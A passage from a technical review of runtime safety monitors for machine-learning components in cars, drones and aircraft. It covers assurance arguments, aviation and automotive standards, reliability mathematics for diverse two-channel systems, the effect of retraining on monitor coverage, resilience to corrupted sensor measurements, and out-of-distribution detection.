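Safety engineers distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a test in which the fog sensor failed in freezing air. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as finding that nobody tested the sensor below zero. To collect defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops with staff from the British Ministry of Defence and Dstl and outside specialists in autonomous systems from the United States and Germany. The table lists the main doubts about guards, with suggested responses from the templates.

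| Doubt | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Nobody has validated the guard's confidence measure well enough | Independent review and analysis |
| The guard sometimes takes too long | Simplify it, and raise an alert when it falls behind |
| An overzealous or insensitive guard makes the wider system unsafe | Analyse the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections for the whole system, and simulate it early |
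| The sensor and guard share inputs, or find the same situations difficult | Use different input data or separate computers, or accept some dependence and allow for it when stating confidence |
| Tests do not cover the whole permitted region | Do more tests |
| The simulated surroundings are too crude to test the guard | Improve the simulation and have others review it |
| The guard goes out of date | Treat this in a separate argument about change |

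These responses vary a lot in value. Engineers can move a guard to a separate computer and then check the design change. "Do more tests" restates the doubt as an instruction and gives no rule for when to stop testing. Independent review of a confidence measure is useful, but reviewers still need data on how the measure behaves when the model is wrong.

Sharing inputs can also cause problems that a simple diagram doesn't show. Workshop participants raised the possibility of Byzantine failures, in which a faulty component sends different information to different recipients. For example, a damaged data link might report a lorry at 60 metres to the guard and at 90 metres to the braking system. Both would then be working correctly, but with inconsistent data.

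The last doubt in the table deserves more attention than it gets in the templates' argument about guards. Developers retrain neural networks often. If a new version of the detector finds lorries only up to 40 metres away in fog, where the old one reached 45, the fog guard's threshold is wrong even though the guard hasn't changed. A guard that uses a learned confidence score is even more vulnerable to retraining. According to the templates, engineers must recalibrate the threshold for that score after any change to the model, which may be impractical for some applications. A guard that checks only the vehicle's position against a geofence avoids the problem.

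When engineers accept a doubt, they can record it in the tree next to the claim it weakens. They start with the confidence the evidence alone would justify, assess how much the doubts reduce it, and state what remains. Another side claim has to justify this reduction, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe the rules for making it as a research topic. In practice, engineers often work on each doubt until they judge that it no longer matters and then call their confidence "adequate".

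Expert workshops suit the first half of this work, which is finding gaps in the safety argument. A good objection can expose a gap even if only one person in the room thought of it. But the list has no frequencies or ranking, so a reader can't tell whether slow guards or shared inputs cause more accidents. A workshop also can't show that the list is complete, because experts with similar training may all overlook the same failure. The authors describe a systematic process for finding and assessing defeaters as unfinished research. Experiments and operating records are needed to show whether the suggested responses work.

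### Whether a guard may use machine learning

Workshop participants also doubted that anyone could fully verify a guard containing machine learning, and thought its behaviour would be too complex in practice. The templates avoid both problems in their main example by using guards without machine learning. They give designers who still want machine learning in a guard two options, which are to use only learning algorithms that engineers can verify, or to argue that the guard is reliable enough instead of arguing that it is correct.

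Bloomfield and Rushby explain how much that change of argument loses. A conventional guard may be simple enough for engineers to claim that it is probably free of faults. This is much stronger than claiming a low failure rate, because a guard without faults does what its specification requires even in the rare situations that the network handles badly. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that anyone could make the same claim for a learned model in a real application, since its failures are too easy to find. They blame the lack of a specification and the complexity of the learning process. Both reasons apply to a learned guard as much as to the component it watches.

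The case for learned guards starts with the narrow range of accidents that emergency braking addresses. Bloomfield and Rushby cite data on 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers, grouped into 37 categories. They also report American Automobile Association tests in which the braking systems then on sale gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions. A guard that recognises other road users could respond to more kinds of danger, and do so earlier and more gently.

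Bloomfield and Rushby also report an opposing view, that a simple guard might be enough if engineers could show that it always picks the right response. Accidents have many causes, but at the last second a car can essentially only brake or swerve. Showing that the guard always chooses correctly is hard, though, because swerving is safe only if the next lane is empty, and checking this requires solving the perception problem that the simple guard was supposed to avoid.

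A learned guard could at least have an easier task than the component it checks. The main system has to distinguish a cyclist from a parked van to predict how the object will move. A guard could skip that step and draw a generous box around every object. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no current method that would give credible assurance for such a guard, although intuitively it should be more trustworthy.

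Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways of arranging the system's parts. In all of them, learned perception builds a "world model", a record of where the other road users are and what the road looks like. A guard that uses the same world model as the main system has the same gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby think that giving the guard its own perception system and world model adds little unless something compares the two models, because the guard's model may be the one that is wrong. They prefer to let different perception systems contribute to a single model, though they rate this arrangement as weakly assured. They give the label "assured" only to arrangements that add a conventional backup, such as emergency braking.

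The layered design puts a learned guard in front of the conventional backup. For example, a car approaches an object that might be a cardboard box. The main system classifies it as a box and prepares to drive over it. The backup cannot classify objects, so when the car gets close it detects an obstruction and brakes hard. A learned guard that treats the object as an unknown obstruction from further away could change lanes before then.

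For the learned guard, engineers need to show only that hard braking is rare, which they can test. Twenty cars that each drive 500 kilometres a day cover 10,000 kilometres daily, enough to show within a few weeks whether emergency stops happen more often than once in 10,000 kilometres. By comparison, Bloomfield and Rushby mention one death per billion miles as a modest target for self-driving cars, which no test fleet could demonstrate before the cars went into service.

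But the layered argument works only for dangers that the backup covers. If the backup cannot prevent sideways collisions at junctions, the learned guard is the last protection against them, and the car's safety at junctions is then only weakly assured. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the coverage of a conventional backup in a self-driving car needs careful justification.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose to widen the coverage with several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions, which they call a micro-ODD. In dense traffic, the backup might be a forward-looking radar that triggers emergency braking. On a motorway, it might be a longer-range camera with conventional image processing that slows the car. A detector chooses the backup that fits the current conditions. Engineers have to assure this detector too, because if it classified a traffic jam as an open motorway, it would select the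 wrong backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task may be simple enough to do without machine learning. That is probably true for distinguishing a jam from an open road, but a junction, where the backup has to predict which way other drivers will turn, looks much harder to protect in this way.

The dispute is therefore partly about which claim a guard has to support. In a geofenced drone, a conventional guard can support the main safety claim, and adding machine learning would only make the guard harder to verify. In a city car, a guard needs learned perception to cover some dangers, but such a guard cannot yet support the main safety claim alone. The TIGARS recommendations by Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers to weigh the benefits of diversity against the extra complexity and the extra openings for an attacker, a caution that applies to every layered design.

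### What the standards require

Of the three main standards and guidelines, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) deals with guards most directly. It replaced the 2017 edition, and ASTM listed it as active in 2026. It calls the monitored component the "complex function", which can be a neural network, off-the-shelf software or even a person. In the example of the aircraft ground-collision system, the complex function is the pilot.

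Everything around the complex function has to be "assured", including the guard, the recovery function, the switch between them and an "input manager" that checks incoming data. "Assured" means that there is enough evidence that developers built the component with acceptable rigour. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft sets the required level of rigour. The architecture therefore doesn't allow a guard that nobody can assure, which makes ASTM's position close to that of the Adelard templates.

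The input manager may be a weak point. It receives unassured data, checks them for valid ranges and consistency, and passes them to the guard as assured. These checks work for the compass in ASTM's example, because a heading of 400 degrees is plainly wrong, but they work less well for a list of obstacles from a neural network. If one obstacle is missing, the remaining entries can still all be within range and consistent with each other. An aircraft could therefore follow the architecture and still give its guard faulty data, unless the designer requires much stronger checks than the standard's examples suggest.

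ASTM also requires designers to calculate where the protection works. For each recovery function, they find the set of operating points at which they can show that it keeps the aircraft safe. For each guard, they find the set of points at which they can show that it detects misbehaviour. If *D*<sub>R</sub> is the union of the recovery sets and *D*<sub>M</sub> is the union of the guard sets, the coverage is

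*D* = *D*<sub>R</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>M</sub>

so a point counts only if at least one guard and at least one recovery work there. Take a drone whose position guard works wherever it has a good satellite signal and whose automatic landing works only over open ground. Two fields on either side of a town are covered, but the town between them is not, and the designer must make sure that the drone does not rely on the system there.

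The formula does not pair each guard with a recovery that suits its alarm. Suppose the drone gets a second guard, for low altitude, and a second recovery, which is to climb. The town now counts as covered, because the drone can detect that it is too low and climb. But if the drone loses its position there, climbing does not help and it still has nowhere to land. A separate requirement therefore has to ensure that the guard selects a suitable recovery. The side claim in the Adelard tree has to solve the same problem.

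Designers must also measure every delay from the sensor's input to the end of the recovery, and they must set a trigger threshold that keeps the aircraft within its bounds. ASTM only recommends (using "should" rather than "shall") an acceptable false-alarm rate and the avoidance of rapid switching, and it sets no numerical limit for either. A designer could therefore comply with the standard using a guard that intervenes so often that operators want to turn it off.

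According to ASTM, developers who follow the 2021 edition can update the complex function after certification with little further approval work. This is plausible for a guard that checks only the aircraft's behaviour. But if the guard depends on the network's confidence score or on a measured detection range, each update to the network may require new tests of the guard, which would remove much of this benefit.

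European aviation guidance starts from the machine-learning component and the conditions for which its developers designed it, called its operational design domain (ODD). According to a poster from the German Aerospace Center by Torens and Gupta (2025), certification guidance requires supervision of the environmental conditions during operation and calls for a check that they match the training distribution. This amounts to requiring an environment guard. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, add that EASA's current guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the component's ODD. Developers are therefore obliged to address the workshop doubt about incomplete tests. This is a heavy obligation because an ODD with six conditions, such as altitude, light, rain, snow,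 fog and speed, has a million combinations to consider if engineers try ten values of each.

Developers largely decide for themselves how to meet these objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system's operation into evidence about the learned component. This step is crucial for an environment guard because it determines the threshold. For example, if a rule allows the aircraft to fly in "light fog", the developer has to convert that into the minimum visibility, in metres, at which the network still works.

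EASA has published two drafts since the guidance of March 2024. The first is the rulemaking proposal of November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it would be open for comment for three months and that it concerns systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The second is a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June and opened for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, which may operate with no person present. When a guard raises an alarm, a pilot can carry out the recovery, but if nobody is present, the system has to do it alone.

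In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also applies the logic of guards to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

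For road vehicles, the closest counterpart is UL 4600, a standard for products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition added autonomous lorries in March 2023 (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). In 2026, the American standards institute's shop still listed that edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent. Developers have to produce a safety case that addresses the topics UL prescribes, and a claim tree like Adelard's fits this approach well. A carmaker with a learned guard could in principle present its argument, including the side claims, for an assessor to judge, whereas under ASTM's architecture the guard would first have to qualify as assured.

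## Probability theory: how much safety a guard can add

A safety case for a guarded system needs a figure for how often the primary component and its guard fail together. Multiplying their separate failure rates gives that figure only if the failures are independent. For example, if two detectors each miss 15 per cent of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 2.25 per cent of the time (0.15 × 0.15). Under the same assumption, if five detectors vote and each is right 90 per cent of the time, at least three of them are right 99.1 per cent of the time.

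Both results assume that detectors fail independently, so one detector's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody can feasibly check this assumption. At the failure rates that matter for safety, joint failures would be too rare for testers to see enough of them.

### Why hard cases break independence

Suppose that one scene in ten is hard, for instance because the pedestrian is wearing dark clothes at night. Each of two detectors misses 60 per cent of pedestrians in hard scenes and 10 per cent in easy ones, an average of 15 per cent. Both miss the pedestrian in 36 per cent of hard scenes and 1 per cent of easy ones, or 4.5 per cent of all scenes. That is twice the 2.25 per cent obtained by multiplying their average miss rates, even though the detectors' errors are independent within each kind of scene. When the first detector misses a pedestrian,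 the chance that the scene is hard rises from 10 to 40 per cent, so the chance that the second detector also misses rises from 15 to 30 per cent.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula. If two components have failure probabilities *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, they fail together with probability

*p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

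where θ is a component's chance of failing on a particular input. The covariance term measures how far the same inputs are hard for both. In the example it is 2.25 per cent, as large as the product itself. It can also be negative. If one detector struggled in one tenth of the scenes and the other in a different tenth, they would fail together in only 2.0 per cent of scenes. Engineers try to achieve this when they pair a camera with a radar, but they can rarely measure the covariance well enough to put it in a safety case.

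Shared failures weaken voting too. If five detectors are each right 90 per cent of the time, but 5 per cent of scenes defeat all five and the remaining errors are independent, the majority is right 94.9 per cent of the time. The vote's error rate is about six times what it would be if all the errors were independent.

Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which programs written separately for the same task did not fail independently. Using several versions still improved reliability considerably on average, but engineers lack a way to tell how much it improves a particular system. Bloomfield and Rushby add that hard cases don't seem to become rarer as developers work through them, so more training may not make failures independent.

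### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking a different question about the second component. Their idea grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station's main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that they contained no faults, so the requirement was at most one failure per thousand demands. The second protection system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor.

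The second system is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning it would never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it ran. Nobody can be certain of this, so engineers estimate *p*<sub>B</sub>, which now stands for the probability that the system is imperfect. The argument has three steps.

1. The whole system fails only if both parts fail. If the simple part is perfect, this never happens.
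2. If the simple part is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex part does. The probability of a joint failure is then at most the probability that the complex part fails and the simple part is imperfect.
3. Imperfection is a fixed fact about a design and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Knowing that the simple part has a fault somewhere therefore says nothing about whether the complex part will fail today, and engineers may multiply the two probabilities.

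The system therefore fails on a demand with probability at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>. Multiplying is valid even if some cases are hard, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect backup fails in all of them.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the independence with two urns. One contains a ball for every demand the system could meet, coloured black if the complex part fails on that demand. The other contains a ball for every program the backup's developers might have written, coloured black if the program is faulty. Drawing a black ball from the first urn doesn't change the chance of drawing one from the second.

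The argument treats both probabilities as known, but in practice they are estimates, and one observation can change both. If the complex part fails in a test, for example, the assessors may suspect that its developers misunderstood the safety requirements, and they would then also trust the backup less. Littlewood and Rushby handle such doubts by adding *C*, the probability of a common cause that defeats both parts. The bound becomes approximately

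*C* + *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>

where the capital letters stand for the assessors' estimates. In their example, the complex part fails on one demand in a thousand (10⁻³), the assessors are 99 per cent confident that the backup is perfect (so *P*<sub>B</sub> is 10⁻²), and *C* is 10⁻⁵. The system then fails on at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of demands, or one in 50,000. Half of that comes from common causes. If both other estimates improved to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, so in such a system better components soon stop helping.

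Another method, which Littlewood developed with Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Assessors who are 95 per cent confident that the complex part's probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 per cent confident that the backup's probability of being imperfect is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85 per cent confident that the system's probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻⁸. They don't have to judge how the two beliefs depend on each other, but the method does not bound the failure probability within the remaining 15 per cent of doubt.

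*P*<sub>B</sub> is the hardest number to justify. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for a very simple or formally verified design, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing such a probability. A single failed test would prove that the backup is imperfect, but successful tests do little to establish that it is perfect, because a program with a tiny failure rate could pass just as many. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues found that under sufficiently cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successful tests would not increase confidence in perfection.

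Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability of at most a small ε. This adds about ε to the bound. They suggest that an ε of about 10⁻⁴ is practically as good as perfection for a reactor that might need a hundred emergency shutdowns in its lifetime. That value is reasonable for the backup alone, but in Littlewood and Rushby's example it would raise the bound from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. To keep most of the benefit in that example, engineers would need an ε nearer 10⁻⁶, which is much harder to show by testing.

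### Adding the cost of false alarms

A second component that can shut down a reactor can also do so needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby include this in a formula for risk, where risk is how often a failure happens multiplied by what it costs:

risk per year ≤ *c*<sub>1</sub> × *d* × (*C* + *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>) + *c*<sub>A</sub> × *g*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> × *g*<sub>B</sub> × *Q*<sub>B</sub>

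The first term covers missed shutdowns, where *d* is the number of demands per year and *c*<sub>1</sub> is the cost of missing one. The second covers needless shutdowns by the complex part, which happen *g*<sub>A</sub> times a year and cost *c*<sub>A</sub> each. The third covers needless shutdowns by the backup, where *Q*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that its design can cause any and *g*<sub>B</sub> is how often it would cause them if it can.

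Only the first term shrinks when demands are rare. With two demands a year and the figures above, the reactor misses at most 4 × 10⁻⁵ shutdowns a year. If *Q*<sub>B</sub> is 10⁻² and a faulty backup would shut the reactor down needlessly once a year, the backup adds 10⁻² needless shutdowns a year, 250 times the upper bound on missed ones. This is acceptable if a needless shutdown only loses some electricity, but not if it is dangerous.

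Runtime guards need a slightly different formula, because a self-driving car's detector works continuously and has no separate demands. Littlewood and Rushby call this a monitored architecture. If the primary component violates a safety requirement *f*<sub>A</sub> times an hour, then

undetected violations per hour ≤ *M*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>

false alarms per hour ≤ *M*<sub>2</sub> + *g*<sub>B</sub> × *Q*<sub>B</sub>

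where *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> cover failures of anything the guard shares with the primary component, such as a camera. Multiplying each line by its cost and adding the two gives the risk.

Suppose a detector makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, the guard has one chance in a thousand of being imperfect, and a shared camera causes an undetected error once in a million hours. The bound is 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is about 90 times lower than the detector's own error rate, but the shared camera accounts for ten elevenths of the bound, so a better guard program would hardly help. The formula also covers only detection. If the recovery action fails after one correct alarm in a hundred, it adds another 10⁻⁶ per hour and nearly doubles the total.

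A guard may have to meet a stricter limit for false alarms than for missed detections. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a *P*<sub>B</sub> of 10⁻³ is enough to reduce missed detections usefully, but that *Q*<sub>B</sub> may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if a false alarm is costly. Testing can relax the limit on *Q*<sub>B</sub> by showing that even an imperfect guard would rarely raise a false alarm. Aircraft guidelines already use similar reasoning, suggesting that a system needing the highest level of assurance, Level A, can consist of a Level C primary component with a Level A monitor.

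### Which guards could be perfect

A guard's program can be perfect only with respect to the property it checks, and that property may be a poor sign of danger. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as evidence of a faulty data connection. The aircraft was stalling and actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as its designers had specified.

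"Fidelity" here means how well the property a guard checks matches the danger. It varies between situations, so engineers have to measure it as a success rate and cannot claim it is perfect. The table shows this test applied to the three kinds of guard.

| Guard | Could its program be perfect? | Does the property match the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour guard that keeps a drone inside a geofence | Plausibly | Closely, if the measured position is right |
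| Behaviour guard that checks whether reported objects jump or vanish | Plausibly, for simple rules | Only partly, because a detector can consistently miss a pedestrian |
| Environment guard with a light or fog sensor | Plausibly | Only partly, because the detector can also fail in good light |
| Environment guard with a learned confidence score | No current method could show it | Only statistically |
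| Health guard that checks neuron activity or the stability of an answer | Perhaps, for the calculation itself | Only statistically |

The geofence is the best candidate for the strong claims based on possible perfection. It belongs to the class that Bloomfield and Rushby call assuredly guarded, and they reserve such claims for that class. To make one for a fog sensor, engineers have to narrow it to "the guard raises an alarm whenever visibility falls below 55 metres". They then need separate evidence that links this threshold to the detector's errors. Hard cases weaken that link, because a scene can cause the detector to err in clear air, when the fog guard raises no alarm.

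Most health guards fail the test if they have to detect whether the network's answer is wrong. Engineers know, for example, that the stability check described by Bloomfield and colleagues misses some errors, so *P*<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the formula shows no safety benefit from the guard. Such a guard may still catch most errors in practice, but engineers have to measure how many it catches when used with a particular network.

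### From errors per frame to alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a test can be intolerable on the road. A guard that checks 20 camera frames a second checks 72,000 an hour. If it raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of them, it raises 72 an hour. To raise only one in a thousand hours, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per frame.

The usual remedy is to wait until several frames agree. Requiring five in a row delays the guard by four frames, or 0.2 seconds. The car in the earlier fog example, moving at 20 m/s, travels 4 metres in that time, so it would need 54 metres to stop instead of 50. If errors in successive frames were independent, five false alarms in a row would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and the guard would raise a false alarm about once in 1.6 million years.

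But successive frames show almost the same scene, so a reflection on a wet road that confuses the guard in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. Suppose each bad frame has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. The 72 bad frames an hour then arrive in about seven bursts averaging ten frames each. About two thirds of the bursts last five frames or more, so the guard still raises 4.7 false alarms an hour. Zhao and colleagues make a related point about reactors, where they count a demand as the whole episode from the first departure from safe operation to shutdown, not as a single cycle of the control program.

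Waiting also makes the guard slower to detect real problems. If it has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real problem in each frame, independently of the other frames, it has a 59 per cent chance of detecting it in all of the first five. Requiring detection in any three of the five would raise this to 99.1 per cent, by the same calculation as for the five voting detectors, but would produce more false alarms.

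Whether 4.7 false alarms an hour are acceptable depends on the recovery action. If one needless emergency stop in 10,000 led to a collision, the guard would cause nearly five collisions in every 10,000 hours. The detector in the earlier example made only one dangerous error in that time, so the car would be safer without the guard. If the guard only slowed the car slightly, the same false-alarm rate might be just annoying.

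### How training the primary component changes the guard's effectiveness

A guard's coverage is the share of accidents it prevents. If a car would crash once in 1,000 hours without its guard and the coverage is 90 per cent, the guarded car should crash once in 10,000 hours. Engineers would like to measure coverage only once. Developers could then keep improving the neural network and multiply its new crash rate by the same 10 per cent to get the guarded car's rate.

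Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and they saved five versions of the network at successive stages of training. The guard measured the distance and relative speed of obstacles with a lidar, a laser scanner that the network did not use, and applied emergency braking. It used no machine learning.

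Each network drove 2,400 scenarios without the guard, and each drive ended in a crash or at the destination. The team then replayed the recorded drives with the guard active and allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth, which had more training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without guard | Coverage | Crashes per km with guard |
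|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four conditions, the fifth network drove more safely than the second without the guard, but the car crashed more often with the fifth network when the guard was active. This difference in crashes was small enough to be due to chance in normal traffic, but it was 18 per cent with twice as many vehicles. If engineers had measured the coverage with the second network and assumed it still held for the fifth, they would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39 per cent.

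Coverage can fall without the car becoming more dangerous. Suppose a network would cause 100 crashes without a guard, and the guard prevents 80 of them. If training removes 60 of those 80, coverage falls from 80 to 50 per cent, but the car still has 20 crashes. It becomes less safe only if training also introduces new crashes that the guard cannot prevent. That must have happened in the simulation, since the rate of unprevented crashes rose.

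Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen and make no claim about how common it is. Their best network still crashed about once every three kilometres, and all five versions came from a single training run. The guard also could not cause accidents in their set-up. Its false-alarm rate was between 0.4 and 1 per cent, which would mean 144 to 360 false alarms an hour if counted per simulation step, at ten steps a second.

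Even so, the result makes it less likely that developers can freely update a network while keeping the same guard. This guard had its own sensor and used no information from inside the network, yet its coverage still depended on which mistakes the network made. A perfect guard would avoid the problem by catching every kind of mistake. For any other guard, Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the network and guard together after each change.

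### When the guard's own measurements are corrupted

Some models allow for a guard that makes random errors. Al-Eryani describes a 2026 model by Kaczmarek that calculates a limit on the risk of failure over a fixed period from the guard's measured rates of missed detections and false alarms and the spread of its delays. In the simplest case, a guard that randomly misses 1 per cent of dangers has about a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one of ten dangers.

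This calculation fails if someone deliberately corrupts the guard's measurements, because an attacker doesn't choose moments at random and may be able to make the guard miss all ten dangers. Suppose a car has two speed sensors, one reading 50 km/h and the other 80. If an attacker may control either of them, nobody can tell from the two readings which is right, but a third, uncorrupted sensor would show which one is.

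Al-Eryani proves a general version of this for systems that obey linear equations. If an attacker can corrupt *q* measurements, the guard needs enough measurements to work out the system's state after losing any 2*q* of them. The number doubles because the attacker can alter *q* measurements so that the readings match a harmless state in which a different *q* had been altered. With fewer measurements, a safe and an unsafe situation can produce identical readings. Any guard must then either raise the alarm in both, interrupting a system that is working properly, or stay silent in both, which is dangerous. Neither more computing power nor a better detection method helps. A guard with too few measurements is vulnerable at any noise level, and having enough guarantees safety only if they are free of random noise.

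If the guard can't tell the situations apart, its best strategy, according to Al-Eryani, is to consider every state that fits the readings and act on the most dangerous one. In simulation, a guard that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation of the readings never raised the alarm, and the system left its safe region. A guard that acted on the most dangerous state switched to the backup controller in time. The attacker can still force that switch at will, so the attack causes a loss of service instead of a safety failure.

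The requirement is sometimes less strict, because a guard only has to determine which side of a safety boundary the system is on. In Al-Eryani's model of a six-cell mobile network, a guard that needed the load on every cell could tolerate one corrupted measurement, while a guard that needed only the total load could tolerate three. These numbers are specific to a small, simplified network, but the mechanism is general.

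Measurements that the attacker cannot influence help even more. Three such counters were enough to determine the model network's state, so the guard could stay safe even if all six other measurements were false.

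## Experiments on environment guards: detecting unfamiliar conditions and inputs

A dedicated sensor can detect a large change, such as darkness, a drone turning upside down or a departure from the permitted area, but detecting a subtle change requires statistics over several inputs. For example, grease slowly collecting on a camera lens makes the pictures softer and dimmer, but any one of them could have been taken through a clean lens on a dull day.

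Changes also differ in speed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of lights failing in a warehouse where a robot works and plants growing around a farm robot. A guard can detect the light failure from one reading, but it can detect the slow change only by comparing averages. If images become darker by 0.3 standard deviations, no single image will look unusual. But the average of 400 independent images normally varies by only 0.05 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.3 is six times the normal variation. Successive video frames are strongly correlated, so the guard would have to spread those 400 images over a long period.

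### Checking the stated conditions

To check an operational design domain (ODD) directly, engineers write it as conditions on measurable quantities, such as "visibility is at least 55 metres and altitude is below 120 metres". During operation, the guard measures each quantity and checks whether the whole statement is true. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines ODD monitoring in this way and lists measurement error as an open problem. Engineers can allow for a known error by moving the threshold. If a fog sensor may read up to 10 per cent too high, a reading of 60 metres could mean a true visibility of 54.5 metres, so the guard has to raise the alarm at any reading below 60.5 metres.

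*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) points out that the range of a single parameter can be obvious, while the connections between parameters are almost impossible to define beforehand. For example, a self-driving car's network may cope with heavy rain at noon and with dry weather at dusk, but fail in heavy rain at dusk. A guard that checks rain and light separately would let the car drive on. The paper's method excludes neural detectors because they would need their own assurance and even their own ODD.

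Direct checks also miss gaps in the network's training, which Hodge and colleagues illustrate with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, and a position check can keep the car in Europe. But a rare European sign is inside the ODD even if it appeared in only a few training images, so every stated condition still holds when the car reaches it.

### Measuring distance from the training data

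A statistical guard tries to recognise such inputs by comparing them with the training data. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features. These may be simple, such as average brightness, or come from a layer inside the network, in which case the method overlaps with health guards. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains how to use these features to decide when to raise an alarm.

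1. For each feature, calculate the mean and standard deviation over the training data. An input's Z-score is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. If the feature follows a bell curve, about 99.7 per cent of values have a Z-score between −3 and 3, so the guard could reject anything outside that range.
2. Measure how the features vary together, because an input can be normal in each feature and still be a very unusual combination.
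3. Combine the Z-scores into one number, the Mahalanobis distance, which takes these relationships into account.

Take two features of a drone's camera images, the brightness of the upper half and the brightness of the lower half. Suppose they have a correlation of 0.9, because both halves are brighter on a sunny day. On a very bright day, both Z-scores might be 2. If the drone turns upside down, the upper half shows the ground and the lower half shows the sky, so the Z-scores might be −2 and 2. Each is still within the limit of 3. For two features with correlation ρ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

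*d*² = (*z*<sub>1</sub>² − 2ρ*z*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>²) / (1 − ρ²)

This gives a distance of 2.1 for the bright day and 8.9 for the upside-down drone, so a threshold of 4 would easily separate them.

Density methods estimate how common inputs of a given kind were in the training data. One approach uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. It usually rebuilds familiar pictures well, so a large difference between a picture and its rebuilt copy suggests the picture is unfamiliar.

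Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that a large distance between features is not the same as unfamiliarity. For instance, a network trained only to tell cars from lorries might have features for little except length and height. A garden shed the size of a lorry would then have features close to those of lorries. They make the same objection to methods that treat a network's uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliarity, and find that larger models and more data do not solve the problem. Density methods avoid this mistake, but Li and colleagues find that these methods have fundamental limitations of their own.

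### Learning a confidence score

The probabilities that a classifier assigns to its possible answers are a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar, even though they look like a measure of confidence. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability of at least 0.95.

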